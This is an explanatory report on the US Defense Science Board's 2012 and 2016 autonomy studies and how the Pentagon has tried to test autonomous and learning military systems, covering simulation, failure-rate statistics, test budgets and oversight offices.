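# Testing autonomous and learning military systems: the Defense Science Board studies of 2012 and 2016 and what followed

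## How the Pentagon tests weapons, and why autonomous software is hard to test

The Defense Science Board was a panel of outside experts that advised the US Secretary of Defense on science and technology until 2026. In July 2012 and June 2016 it published studies of autonomous systems, which choose their own actions within limits that their designers and supervisors set. Both studies covered research, purchasing and the plans of adversaries. In both, the board also warned about test and evaluation, which means running a system, or a model of it, to collect data and judging the system from those data. The Pentagon had built its test methods for machines that behave in ways engineers can specify in advance. In 2012 the board called for new techniques suited to autonomy, and in 2016 it said the existing methods were inadequate for software that learns.

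### An adviser without authority

The encyclopedia entry *Defense Science Board* dates the board's founding to 1956. Under the *DSB Charter* of May 2022, up to 40 members, many from private industry, studied questions from the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering. They received expenses but no pay. Task forces did the detailed work and reported to the full board, which alone could send recommendations to the department. Officials "may act upon" the advice, in the charter's words, but were not obliged to. The board's 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, carries a notice in its opening pages that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's position, although the covering memorandum endorses every finding and urges adoption. A later policy that resembles a board recommendation may have come from the board, or from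 people who had reached the same view on their own.

On 29 January 2026 the War Department (2026), a name some offices of the Department of Defense have used since 2025, announced that Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved merging the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory panel. The merged Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026), filed on 25 February, keeps the limit of 40 members, the requirement to report through the under secretary for research and the phrase "may act upon". It lapses after two years unless the department renews it. Testing is still on the board's agenda, though in a different form. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) scheduled three closed days in May on whether a missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, should join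 the department's official list of major test ranges.

### One aircraft, five kinds of check

Suppose an unmanned surveillance aircraft must return to base after losing its radio link. In 2012 the Defense Science Board counted automatic return to base among the proven capabilities that the services were not using enough. The simplest specification might require the aircraft to climb to 2,000 metres after 30 seconds without a signal, fly to a stored point beside the home airfield, and land.

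Verification means checking that the builders met that specification, for example that the aircraft waits 30 seconds and levels off at the right height. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions of use. An aircraft can pass verification but fail validation. The jammer that cuts the radio link may also block satellite navigation, in which case an aircraft built to the specification climbs to 2,000 metres as required but then flies in the wrong direction.

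Developmental and operational testing are stages of work run by different people. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes both. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers collect feedback on a design before production or deployment begins. For the aircraft, they would cut the link over a test range many times, look for faults and fix them. In operational testing, the people who will use the weapon operate it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139* defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". An ordinary crew would therefore fly a mission while an opposing team jammed the link, and evaluators independent of the developer would judge the result. Developmental testing is mostly for verification,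 and operational testing is mostly for validation.

In regression testing, testers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that nothing that worked has broken. This requires a known change, so that they can compare the system before and after it. If the contractor rewrites the route planner to save fuel, for example, testers repeat the earlier link-loss flights, because the new planner might do better in calm air but run the aircraft out of fuel in a headwind.

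### Who oversees the testing

In 2012 a single official, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, oversaw both weapons buying and the developmental test office, which oversees test planning while a weapon is designed and built. The board's 2012 report went to this official. Congress has since divided the post. The 2015 edition of the U.S. Code lists one under secretary, and the current text lists two, one for acquisition and sustainment and one for research and engineering. Developmental testing went to the research side. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists its supervision among the research under secretary's legal duties, and GAO places today's developmental test office there.

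The President appoints the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Under the U.S. Code, the Director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition and may give views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The same law limits the Director's role in developmental testing to giving advice, which keeps the office from evaluating its own work. For autonomous software, the drawback is that the people who judge the finished system have little say over whether it is designed to be testable.

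The Director's office has shrunk since the Secretary ordered cuts in May 2025. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its oversight list dropped from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had risen. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website, and that two members of Congress had written to demand an explanation.

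Under Title 10, Section 4173 of the U.S. Code, the Test Resource Management Center reviews the services' test budgets, certifies whether they are adequate, and must approve significant changes to test facilities. It does not evaluate weapons itself. It also runs the department's research programme in the science and technology of testing, which makes it an obvious source of funds for new ways to test autonomy. The center reported to the acquisition under secretary until 2018, when Congress moved it to the research under secretary.

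### Too many situations

If 20 conditions could affect the aircraft's flight home, such as wind, cloud, fuel, jamming and other traffic, and each had only three settings, such as low, medium and high, there would be 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Running them all at one test a second would take about 110 years. These figures are hypothetical, but for any system the number of combinations multiplies with each added condition.

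Simulation only partly solves the problem. A thousand simulators working in parallel would get through the list in about 40 days, but ten more conditions would make the list 59,049 times longer, and the same simulators would need roughly 6,500 years. Order also matters, because losing the radio and then satellite navigation is a different problem from losing them in reverse. If a flight passes through just three situations from the original list in succession, there are 3⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

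Testers use design of experiments, a branch of statistics, to pick a small set of tests from which they can infer the results of the rest. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pairing of settings for any two of the 20 conditions. The inference is sound when performance changes smoothly. For example, an aircraft that holds its course in a 20-knot wind and in a 40-knot wind will very probably hold it at 30. With decision-making software, passing at two neighbouring points is weaker evidence about the points between them, because a slight difference in one sensor reading can make a route planner choose a quite different route.

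### Behaviour that nobody can script

With the simple aircraft, a tester can write down the correct behaviour before take-off and compare the flight with it. Suppose the stored route is replaced by a planner that works out a path from whatever the sensors pick up. Two flights under the same test plan will meet slightly different winds and radar echoes, and the aircraft may take different routes. Testers cannot specify this non-deterministic behaviour in advance, and several of the routes may be good. They have to score outcomes instead, such as the fuel left on landing or the distance kept from forbidden airspace, and measure how often those outcomes are acceptable.

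Evidence of that kind is expensive because it takes many flights. After 300 independent flights without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent under similar conditions. Groups of autonomous systems can also show emergent behaviour, which testers cannot see by examining each system separately. Ten aircraft might each get home safely alone but crowd into the same approach path when one jammer cuts all their links at once.

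### Behaviour that changes after the test

Some software keeps learning after the military has fielded it, so its behaviour changes as it takes in new data. Suppose the aircraft adjusts its planner after every flight. After the first adjustment, it no longer runs the version that passed the test. Regression testing helps little, because the changes are small and frequent, and no single change is an obvious reason to repeat the tests. If a fleet of 50 aircraft learned separately, it would soon have 50 different planners, none of which the testers had approved.

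A system that uses machine learning does not always change after testing. Engineers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers on example data. If they freeze those numbers before fielding, the fielded model is the same one the testers examined. A frozen model still encounters more situations than anyone can test, and its responses don't follow rules written by a person. It may well give identical outputs for identical inputs, but nobody on a test range can reproduce a camera image pixel for pixel. If the developer retrains the model, testers can repeat their tests on the new version. A model that keeps learning in service has all of these problems and also changes after the test.

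### What testers knew before July 2012

Testers had anticipated much of this by 2010, when Thomas Tenorio, an analyst, presented a draft roadmap for testing unmanned and autonomous systems that the Test Resource Management Center had not yet vetted. The roadmap started from the Pentagon's forecast of the unmanned systems it would buy and set out the research testers would need to keep up. It began with single systems on simple missions from 2010 to 2014, moved to teams of systems from 2015, and reached groups collaborating on complex missions between 2020 and 2025. For each period it listed tools to develop, including ways to predict a system's behaviour, to emulate its mission and surroundings, and to test its "world model", the internal picture on which it acts. Tenorio stated that the roadmap did not rest on "clearly understood autonomy test methodologies". The slides present a plan for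 investment and report no trials.

*Autonomous Systems Challenges to Test and Evaluation* (Roske, Kohlberg and Wagner, 2012), a briefing to a defence industry test conference that March, separated automated systems such as elevators, which make prescribed decisions in predictable conditions, from autonomous ones, which make adaptive decisions in unpredictable conditions. It placed the testing challenge with the autonomous systems. It split an autonomous system into three functions and graded each by how hard it is to test. Execution, the physical carrying out of a decision, needed only traditional methods. Perception was "semi-tough" because stimulating the sensors realistically takes special facilities, though testers can compare what the system perceived with what was really there. Decision-making was "tough" because no such ground truth exists for a decision.

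The split helps testers find the cause of a failure. If the returning aircraft lands at the wrong airfield, it may have misread the terrain, read it correctly but chosen badly, or chosen well but failed to steer. Testers can tell these apart only if the designers have kept the functions separate inside the system, so Roske and colleagues wanted testers to work with designers early on. They also wanted testers to examine decision software separately on computers, because there would never be time to test every decision by having a vehicle carry it out.

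Their briefing mentions all the difficulties described above: a "vast scope" of conditions and sequences, unpredictable processes, and algorithms that "constantly evolve" how they decide. It combines the last two by making adaptation part of the definition of "autonomous", which leaves no place for a trained model that its developers freeze before use. They concluded that traditional testing would not be sufficient for autonomous systems, and proposed a new scientific basis for planning tests that would merge control theory, the study of complex systems and a much enlarged design of experiments. They offered no worked example, and they presented the views as their own rather than the Pentagon's.

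The idea that autonomy needed its own test methods was already circulating among testers before the board published its 2012 report. Tenorio cited the March 2010 terms of reference for the board's autonomy study, so the people planning the roadmap knew the study was under way, but they were drafting two years before the report came out. The board's task force finished gathering information in October 2011, five months before the conference briefing, and published its report four months after the briefing.

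## The 2012 report and the first responses, 2012 to 2015

The Defense Science Board's main complaint in July 2012 was that the military used too little autonomy. Its task force blamed poor design, a lack of coordination between the services' research programs, and the rush to send unmanned systems to war. The body of the 125-page report devotes only about three pages to testing, but testing mattered to the larger argument because the task force found that commanders and operators did not trust autonomous functions to work as intended in every situation.

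### Into combat before operational testing

The Defense Science Board found that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the services released it to the field. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently needed robots to deal with roadside bombs and aircraft that could keep watch for long periods, so the services sent them prototypes and unfinished designs. The finding does not rule out contractors' trials during development or tests that the services ran later.

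Troops often learned to use the systems in combat, and used them in ways the designers had not expected. Extra staff had to work around the systems' limitations. Combat was also a poor substitute for operational testing, because most of the flying took place in US-controlled airspace. Even many safe returns there would be little evidence of how an aircraft would get home if an enemy jammed both its radio and satellite navigation.

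The missed tests also left testers with little practice. According to the task force, they had not yet had to certify an autonomous system at the end of its development.

### Why a script is not enough

In a traditional test programme, testers repeat a test, measure the response and compare it with a written specification. They check every requirement individually and use regression testing to cover every path through the software. The Defense Science Board argued that this approach fails when software reacts to its surroundings and makes decisions that nobody scripted, even though those decisions stay within designed limits.

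Suppose the surveillance aircraft that has lost its radio link plans its own way home and meets a storm. It might fly north or south of the storm, or circle until the storm passes. The task force wanted testers to judge whether the system achieves its mission's goal, and to leave it free to change its plans on the way.

The task force also wanted testers to examine the system's decisions, because a good outcome can be due to luck. An aircraft might fly straight at a storm and get home only because the storm weakened. Before a test, testers would use a model of the system to predict what it might decide. During the test, they would record enough data to establish whether its decisions were sound. This requires instruments built into the system, a way to track its position when satellite navigation is unavailable, and a way to compare what its sensors detected with what was there. If several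 autonomous systems work together, testers must also predict how one system's decision will change another's.

No such prediction will be certain, and the task force asked for models that include a measure of uncertainty in their predictions. Its example was Watson, the IBM computer that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and gave its best answer with the basis for it and a level of confidence. A test team's model might likewise give an 80 percent chance that the aircraft will turn north, on the basis that the aircraft gives more weight to fuel than to distance from the storm. The team could then decide where to place its instruments, or whether to fly at all.

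The comparison makes the problem look easier than it is. Quiz questions have right answers, so anyone can check how often Watson is right when it is 80 percent confident. Roske and colleagues had pointed out four months earlier that decisions have no such ground truth. A model may correctly predict that the aircraft will turn north, but this does not show that turning north was a good choice. Checking the model's stated confidence would also take many flights, and one of the main reasons to have a model is to reduce the number of flights.

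The task force wanted tests to cover people as well as software. Earlier Pentagon studies had ranked systems by "levels of autonomy". The task force recommended dropping these scales, because a system can be at several levels at once, and instead recording which decisions a person makes and which the computer makes in each phase of a mission. Tests would then include an aircraft's operator and the commanders who depend on its pictures. Testers would measure workload and check what happens when messages between people and the machine arrive late or not at all.

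They would also check whether improving one part of the system harms another. A planner tuned for the best result in expected conditions may be brittle, meaning it fails badly in unexpected ones. A new sensor may produce more images than analysts can read. The task force wanted measures of brittleness that engineers could use early in development, when changes are still cheap.

### Test ranges and the missing model

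Safety rules made open-air testing even harder. Range staff usually confine an unmanned system to an area based on its planned path. If it strays from the path, they often abort the test, and in many cases a termination system damages or destroys the vehicle. An aircraft designed to avoid storms could therefore be lost if it left its planned path to fly around one.

Ranges had an alternative, risk-based safety, which they had used with some success, mostly for long-range missiles. Safety staff work out how a vehicle moves and how it can fail, and use this to estimate the danger to the public, range workers and expensive equipment. They can then allow more freedom where the danger is low. For an autonomous aircraft, they would also need to model how it makes decisions, which the Defense Science Board found nobody could do in enough detail.

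Evaluators and safety staff thus lacked the same tool. They also faced a circular problem. Safety staff need a trustworthy model before they can let an aircraft choose its own path, but engineers need such flights before they can trust the model. Simulation is the obvious way to begin, but engineers also need to check its results against real flights.

### Five topics, two requests

The Defense Science Board listed five topics for research:

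- ways to define test cases and expected results when nobody can list all the conditions or all the responses;
- methods and metrics for confirming that a system performs, and works with its human supervisor, as intended, and for measuring how far users trust it;
- interfaces that show users the basis of the system's decisions;
- test environments that include direct and indirect users at every relevant level of command;
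- simulation good enough to create meaningful test environments.

This list is from the executive summary, where the task force recommended that the under secretary for acquisition establish a research programme to create the necessary technologies. In chapter 4, it attached a very similar list to a weaker request, asking the same official only to review existing test technology programmes, including those of the Test Resource Management Center, and make sure that they addressed autonomy. The chapter then refers to the results of "this research", as if it had recommended the research programme, and says the department will probably have to improve its test ranges.

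The difference affects how to judge whether the Pentagon followed the advice, because a research programme needs money and staff for years, while an official can finish a review in a few months without changing anything. Neither version includes a budget or a deadline.

A month before the report was published, its two co-chairs presented a shorter version, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012). They put the main testing recommendation under the heading of operations and culture. They also asked for new test techniques as part of acquisition, and wanted the assistant secretary for research to make testing one of four emphases in a joint research programme. The advice therefore reached the department through both the acquisition office, with its test center, and the research laboratories.

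### Learning as a missed opportunity

The 2012 report described machine learning as a technique that the military had neglected. The Defense Science Board observed that engineers wrote the software for existing commercial unmanned vehicles almost entirely by hand, and that these vehicles had little ability to adapt to complex new surroundings. Yet the leading entries in the driverless-vehicle contests run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had all relied heavily on learning. The task force wanted such proven techniques used in working vehicles.

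Most of the shortcomings it listed were about building learning systems. Experts had to label large numbers of training examples by hand. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, took too many attempts to be practical on real robots. Researchers had done much less work on aircraft and vessels than on ground vehicles. Software that looked for unusual events raised too many false alarms.

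The task force saw a learning system's ability to "automatically adapt to novel environments from actual experience" as an advantage. It did not ask how far earlier test results still apply once the system has adapted, and its pages on testing do not mention learning. Neither section explains how to test a system that learns, whether its engineers freeze it before fielding or let it keep changing. The omission had little immediate effect because the vehicles then in service hardly learned at all.

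### What the test center spent

The department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The board, however, had asked for research into testing, and the best record of that research is the budget of the Test Resource Management Center. The center's research programme already included a project called Unmanned and Autonomous System Test, but the programme as a whole was shrinking. In its February 2012 budget document, *Test and Evaluation/Science and Technology* (2012), the Office of the Secretary of Defense requested $92.6 million for the programme for fiscal year 2013. The programme received $84.1 million, mostly because Congress cut the request.

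The figures in the table come from three later budget documents by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, all titled *Test and Evaluation/Science and Technology*. The 2014 document gives the amounts for 2012 and 2013, the 2015 document gives those for 2014 and 2015, and the 2017 document gives the rest.

| Fiscal year | Autonomy test project ($ million) | Whole test research programme ($ million) | Project's share |
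|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.2 | 96.6 | 3% |
| 2013 | 5.3 | 84.1 | 6% |
| 2014 | 5.6 | 81.2 | 7% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 4.3 | 81.0 | 5% |
| 2016 | 4.1 | 89.3 | 5% |
| 2017 (estimate) | 8.8 | 87.1 | 10% |
| 2018 (request) | 9.9 | 89.6 | 11% |

The project's budget grew by two thirds in 2013, but the board's report cannot have caused this. The President had already requested $5.7 million for that year in February 2012, five months before the report came out. The budget then stayed between about $4 million and $6 million until 2016, so the report did not bring a prompt increase. Cumulative totals in the 2017 document imply a final 2015 figure of about $5.2 million, somewhat above the estimate.

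The budget roughly doubled in 2017. The Office of the Secretary of Defense was already planning $9.2 million for that year in March 2014, more than two years before the board's second study came out in June 2016. The officials who made that plan may have had the 2012 report in mind, but they did not mention it in their description of the project. They cited the department's research priorities, of which autonomy was one of seven, and its long-term roadmap for unmanned systems.

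By fiscal year 2023, the programme included a project called Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Science and Technology* (2023) records that Congress added $76.25 million to the project for that year. This addition alone was more than seven times the request for autonomy testing in 2018.

Early funding went to work close to what the board wanted. The Office of the Secretary of Defense explained that the possible interactions between an autonomous system's sensing, reasoning and action create an almost infinite set of test conditions. In 2013 the project began using evolutionary algorithms to search these conditions in simulations that ran the software of a large unmanned submarine. These algorithms try many scenarios, keep those that bring the vehicle closest to failure, and combine and alter them to produce harder ones.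 Testers can then spend their limited time at sea on the conditions most likely to cause trouble, though the search cannot show that no faults remain.

A second tool stress-tested the connections between software components without needing the source code, which matters when a contractor owns the code. It exposed weaknesses in a ground vehicle's command interface. A third tool, a virtual proving ground, fed data about real places into a simulation to predict how a system would behave there. The project's managers tried it at test sites in South Carolina and Maryland. All three tools address prediction or simulation. For 2015, the managers planned to trace data through a system from sensing to perception, decision and action, which would help testers judge the decisions themselves.

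### A research strategy with five goals

The board's influence on research is documented. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), a briefing to a defence industry conference that March, began with the board's 2012 report and its recommendation to create new test techniques. Bornstein led the Autonomy Community of Interest, a group through which Pentagon scientists coordinate research across the services. Testing was one of its four areas of work. The group's web page, the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Autonomy*, describes that area in the words of the board's recommendation without naming the board.

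A working group on testing received its charter in 2014. Its investment strategy for 2015 to 2018, dated May 2015, listed six gaps and five goals. Young (2016), one of the group's three chairs, described the work in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*. Young also quoted the board's report and argued that the Pentagon must change its approach by producing evidence during design as well as in live and simulated tests.

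The five goals follow a system through its life. For the returning aircraft, engineers would first write requirements precise enough for software to check that they are testable and consistent. A minimum fuel reserve on landing would pass this check, but "return safely" would not. Second, they would produce evidence at each level of the design that the aircraft will make appropriate decisions. Third, researchers, developmental testers and operational testers would pool their results so that each group could build on earlier simulations and flights.

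Under the fourth goal, software would monitor the aircraft in real time during use, predict its next actions and intervene before it did something unwanted. Engineers now call the use of a separate monitor like this runtime assurance. Finally, engineers would assemble the evidence into a structured argument that the aircraft is safe. They would use components with evidence of their own so that they could reuse parts of the argument for the next system.

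This goes beyond the board's list. The board wanted testers to predict behaviour before and during a test, while the working group accepted that they could not predict some behaviour and wanted protection against it after fielding. A monitor can enforce a simple limit, such as a border the aircraft must not cross, even when nobody understands how the planner chose its route. It is much less useful for judging whether a route within that limit was wise.

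Young did not accept all of the board's advice. The board had recommended that the services buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle that carries it, which Young said "might be hard to accomplish". Separate software would be easier to examine and update, but engineers designing a planner still have to know what the vehicle's sensors can detect and how sharply it can turn.

The working group had noticed the problem of learning. Bornstein's list of seven lasting gaps ended with the lack of a way to assess "systems that learn and alter behavior over time", which the board had left out in 2012. The group also used money from the assistant secretary for research and engineering to lead a study of licensing as an alternative to conventional certification. A human operator earns a licence by completing training and showing competence at particular tasks. The study would examine whether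 a learning algorithm could have a comparable "pedigree", a documented record of its training and performance. The project was small, and the group planned no further work after it.

Funding for test methods was also limited. Young estimated that only 6 to 9 percent of all autonomy development was going into new ones. Bornstein put the department's research funding for autonomy at $149 million for fiscal year 2015, so the testing share would be roughly $9 million to $13 million. Still, by March 2016 the group had identified 18 projects that might meet the challenges in its strategy. The Test Resource Management Center had commissioned a study of how autonomy would affect test ranges and other facilities, a subject the board had raised. Young also reported that Britain's defence ministry had used the strategy as a baseline for its own engineering guidance.

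### The workshop of August 2015

The Pentagon's developmental test office held a workshop on testing autonomous systems on 24 and 25 August 2015. It was the office's first on the subject, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*, and others followed in 2019 and 2022. The workshop's report repeats, almost word for word, the testing recommendations that Murphy and Shields had presented in June 2012, so the board's advice had again reached the people responsible for test policy.

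The participants sorted the difficulties into eight problem areas, and some of their ideas went further than the board's. One was that testing would have to continue for as long as the aircraft was in service, because a planner that keeps learning soon differs from the version that passed. This raises the question of who would pay for the testing and who could ground a fleet.

Another idea was to plot learning growth curves, which track how a system's performance changes as it gains experience. Testers might plot the share of safe returns after 10, 100 and 1,000 flights. A curve that levels off suggests the aircraft has little more to learn from flights of that kind, and a sudden drop is a reason to ground it. But the curve is an average over the conditions the aircraft has flown in. If nearly all the flights are in calm weather, the curve can keep rising while the planner gets worse at handling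 storms.

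## The 2016 study and the testing of software that learns

The Defense Science Board finished gathering information for its second autonomy study in August 2015, the month of the Pentagon's workshop. The resulting *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) again criticized the military for adopting autonomy too slowly, but it no longer treated learning only as a missed opportunity. It listed difficult questions the board had faced, including how testing can help with learning systems when "every time they are used they change themselves", and how anyone can verify that such systems are learning the right things.

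The board released the study to the public in August 2016. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) focused on the study's proposed experiments and on the threat from adversaries' autonomous systems. Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* noted that the study made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal weapons for offensive use. Neither mentioned the study's finding that the Pentagon's test methods were "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

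### Why a passed test goes out of date

The Defense Science Board argued that testers may have no single correct answer to check learning software against, because with experience the software can discover useful patterns that nobody expected. Suppose the surveillance aircraft learns over a winter that the winds near its base drop after dark, and begins to circle until dusk before flying home. A tester who recorded flying straight home as the correct behavior in autumn would now mark a sensible decision as a fault.

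The order of past inputs matters too. Two aircraft could make the same 20 flights in different orders and end up with different planners. An aircraft jammed on its first flight might treat every later navigation error as an attack, while one jammed on its last flight might not. Twenty flights can occur in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so testers cannot test every order.

The board concluded that systems that learn will "outgrow" their first verification and validation, and that testers should evaluate them routinely for as long as they are in use. In its chapter on trust, the board also allowed for machines that carry out only the behaviours they learned before deployment, and this conclusion does not apply to them.

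An enemy can exploit a system's ability to learn without breaking into its software. The Defense Science Board warned that adversaries might "mis-train" a system by presenting it with misleading situations. For example, they could switch on a jammer whenever an aircraft flew through a safe valley, until the aircraft learned to avoid the valley and fly over their air defences instead.

### Simulate, measure, then fly

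The board's proposed method applies to autonomous systems in general, because any of them may lose contact with the people who would correct its mistakes. Testers first simulate thousands of cases and measure statistically how well the system performs against the required standard. They then test the real system in "corner cases", where several conditions are at their limits together, to check that it behaves as it did in simulation. For the returning aircraft, one corner case might combine a strong headwind, little fuel and heavy jamming.

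The Defense Science Board said this approach had already worked for commercial systems. It cited Israeli Aerospace Industries, which used the robot simulator Gazebo to run many digital experiments. The board gave no figures for how well the simulated results matched real ones.

The 2016 study said the method depends on a simulation that is realistic enough for the programme's needs and whose settings match those of the actual system. Some Pentagon programmes built models to compare early designs and then failed to update them as the design changed. If engineers add a heavy sensor to an aircraft but leave the old weight in the model, the real aircraft may run out of fuel and crash on a flight that the simulated one completes. The board also wanted the department to have full access to the source of every model and all its data.

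Live flights are a legal requirement as well as a check on the model. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) explains that US law does not accept an assessment based only on simulation as operational testing. The report describes how the F-35 fighter programme checked its simulator by flying the same missions in the simulator as in real flight tests and comparing the results. It also warns that simulators can leave out real physical effects, and that a detailed simulator sometimes costs more than a physical test. For the shock trial of the aircraft carrier *Gerald Ford*, a simulation was projected to cost about three times as much as the physical test.

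Agreement at the corners is also weak evidence of what a planner will do between them. The board did not say how many live tests to run or how to choose tests away from the corners.

### What 2,995 flights can prove

The board set no number of runs and no level of confidence. A hypothetical requirement shows why both matter. Suppose the aircraft must fail to get home safely less than once in every 1,000 lost links, and testers want 95 percent confidence that it meets this standard. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a series of independent flights without a failure would be 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each flight. It falls to 5 percent at 2,995 flights:

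0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05

An aircraft that fails on average at least once in 1,000 flights would complete about 3,000 flights without a failure no more than 5 percent of the time. At ten flights a day, that series would take about 300 days. If one flight failed, the testers would need about 4,740 flights in all, with no second failure, to be equally confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The time needed for so many flights is the practical reason to use simulation.

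The result holds only for a fixed system and for conditions like those in the sample. If 1 percent of the flights met a storm, that is only about 30 flights. Thirty flights without a failure support an upper limit of about 10 percent on the failure rate in storms, which is a hundred times higher than the limit for all flights.

If the aircraft adjusts its planner after every flight, the testers have flown 2,995 versions once each, and the next flight will use a version that has never flown. The flights are also not independent, because each one affects the planner used in later flights. At best, the clean record is evidence about the average failure rate of the versions already flown.

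That average can hide a dangerous change. If the first 2,945 versions each fail once in 10,000 flights, and a bad adjustment then raises the rate to 1 in 100 for the last 50, the whole series still has about a 45 percent chance of containing no failure. With no failures, the testers would report that the aircraft met the standard, even though the latest version would fail ten times as often as the standard allows.

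They could instead freeze a copy after each adjustment and repeat all 2,995 runs in simulation. With 50 simulators and one minute per run, this would take about an hour. That is reasonable for an aircraft that updates its planner overnight, provided the simulator is accurate, but useless for one that changes it during a flight.

In 2024 the Defense Science Board similarly distinguished systems by how quickly they must change. Software that recognises major combat vehicles in images is updated infrequently, and the board judged existing test processes "generally adequate" for it. Systems that counter roadside bombs may need changes within days or hours, so the board proposed automated tests with a person reviewing the results. Some electronic warfare systems must adapt faster than a person can react. The board wanted these systems to have limits on their inputs and outputs, which testers would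 check before deployment, and to raise an alert when they receive information unlike their training data.

This narrows the 2016 finding considerably. For testing, how often software changes matters more than whether it learns. When software changes fastest, testers have to approve the limits around it instead of each version.

### Four recommendations without a budget

Four of the study's 26 recommendations bear most directly on testing. The table gives the relevant part of each from the Defense Science Board.

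| Recommendation | Addressed to | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in part) | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Require software that developers can upgrade in steps without repeating regression tests on the full system |
| 3 | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with the developmental test office | Establish a new approach to testing software that learns and adapts |
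| 4 | The department's "test and evaluation community" | Establish a new approach to testing autonomous systems throughout their lives |
| 5 | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Require a consistent strategy for modelling and simulation throughout a system's life |

Recommendation 3 is the only one of the four specifically about software that learns. It suggests borrowing commercial practices and experimenting with test methods for cases where the correct answer changes with context, experience and new data. This goes further than the research topics in the 2012 study, which did not mention learning, but it is still a request to find a test method.

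Under Recommendation 4, testers should start early, repeat their tests through development and fielding, build shared datasets, and include the jamming and cyberattacks they expect from an enemy. They should also write standards for continuous verification and validation. The board also called for research into emergent behaviour, which can occur even in groups of machines that do not learn. Testers would need to show that a group coordinates as intended and that an enemy cannot provoke it into harmful behaviour.

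Recommendation 4 was addressed to a "community", which has no head, so no official was responsible for carrying it out. Recommendations 3, 4 and 5 also have no cost or deadline, whereas the study's practical experiments have budgets, such as $40 million over three years for a team of at least ten unmanned aircraft. Yet the study's co-chairs wrote that the department-wide recommendations, including those on testing, were of "far greater importance" than any single programme. They hoped the experiments would serve as pilots for those recommendations.

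### Logistics as a place to start

The Defense Science Board suggested trying new test methods first on logistics software. Suppose a unit orders 40 water pumps and three depots have them in stock. Several delivery plans may be acceptable, but testers can quickly compare them by arrival time, packing and use of transport. Experienced logisticians can also judge whether a plan is good.

Developers would release the basic ordering functions early, so that users could try them and report problems. Later releases might predict orders, for example by sending supplies before bad weather arrives. A simulated environment would present the software with scenarios, score its plans and track whether they improved. It would include models of human error and would have to contain more knowledge as the software gained functions. If users found the software's behaviour unacceptable, developers would restore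 an earlier version of both its code and what it had learned.

Combat has few measures this clear. A late pump is easy to count, but if the surveillance aircraft turns back early to save itself, nobody may know what it would have seen. A decision may also look good only until the enemy adapts to it. The board proposed starting with the easier problem and then applying the lessons to harder ones. Lessons about releasing and withdrawing versions should carry over well, but the scoring will not, and the board did not say what should replace it. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, by Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, treated that question as a research task.

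The testbed also had no sponsor. The study describes two logistics projects with cost estimates, $10 million for adaptive planning in the Navy and $30 million for a movable robotic warehouse, but neither description mentions the testbed.

### Changing one part at a time

Continuous testing is affordable only if testers do not have to repeat every test after a small change. The Defense Science Board therefore wanted designers to divide systems into modules early on, separating core functions that change slowly from outer functions that change quickly. Developers could then replace a module and test mainly that part, or reuse modules that had passed tests in another system.

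This assumes that the parts do not interact in new ways. Suppose engineers fit the aircraft with a radar that detects storms at 80 kilometres instead of 30. The radar passes its own tests, and the planner is unchanged. But the planner learned from storms at close range, and it now steers the aircraft away from distant ones that would never have crossed its path. The aircraft flies much further and runs low on fuel. Neither module is faulty, so only a test of the two together would reveal the problem.

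The board said only that a modular design "holds the promise" of upgrades with little adverse effect on other parts. Its safeguards were deciding early where to divide the system and red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a design as an enemy would. A red team might find the radar problem, but the board proposed no method for deciding when a partial test is enough.

In 2024 the Defense Science Board recommended separating safety-critical software from other software so that testers could examine it more intensively while developers updated the rest quickly. This works for a program that formats the aircraft's pictures, but it helps less with a route planner, which is one of the parts most likely to learn and can also crash the aircraft.

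### Checks on board

Two of the board's proposals would continue testing after the aircraft enters service. One would add a second processor beside the live control system, as the Navy had already done in its Aegis combat system. The second processor would run a new function and show the operator what effect it would have, while the live system kept control. It could also check commands, rehearse missions and record inputs and decisions for later analysis, like an airliner's flight recorder.

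For the returning aircraft, engineers could run a new planner for months while the old one flies the aircraft, and count how often the two disagree. They would learn less about what happens after a disagreement. If the new planner would turn north but the old one turns south, every later sensor reading comes from the southern route. Engineers would need a simulation or a real flight to find out whether the northern route was better.

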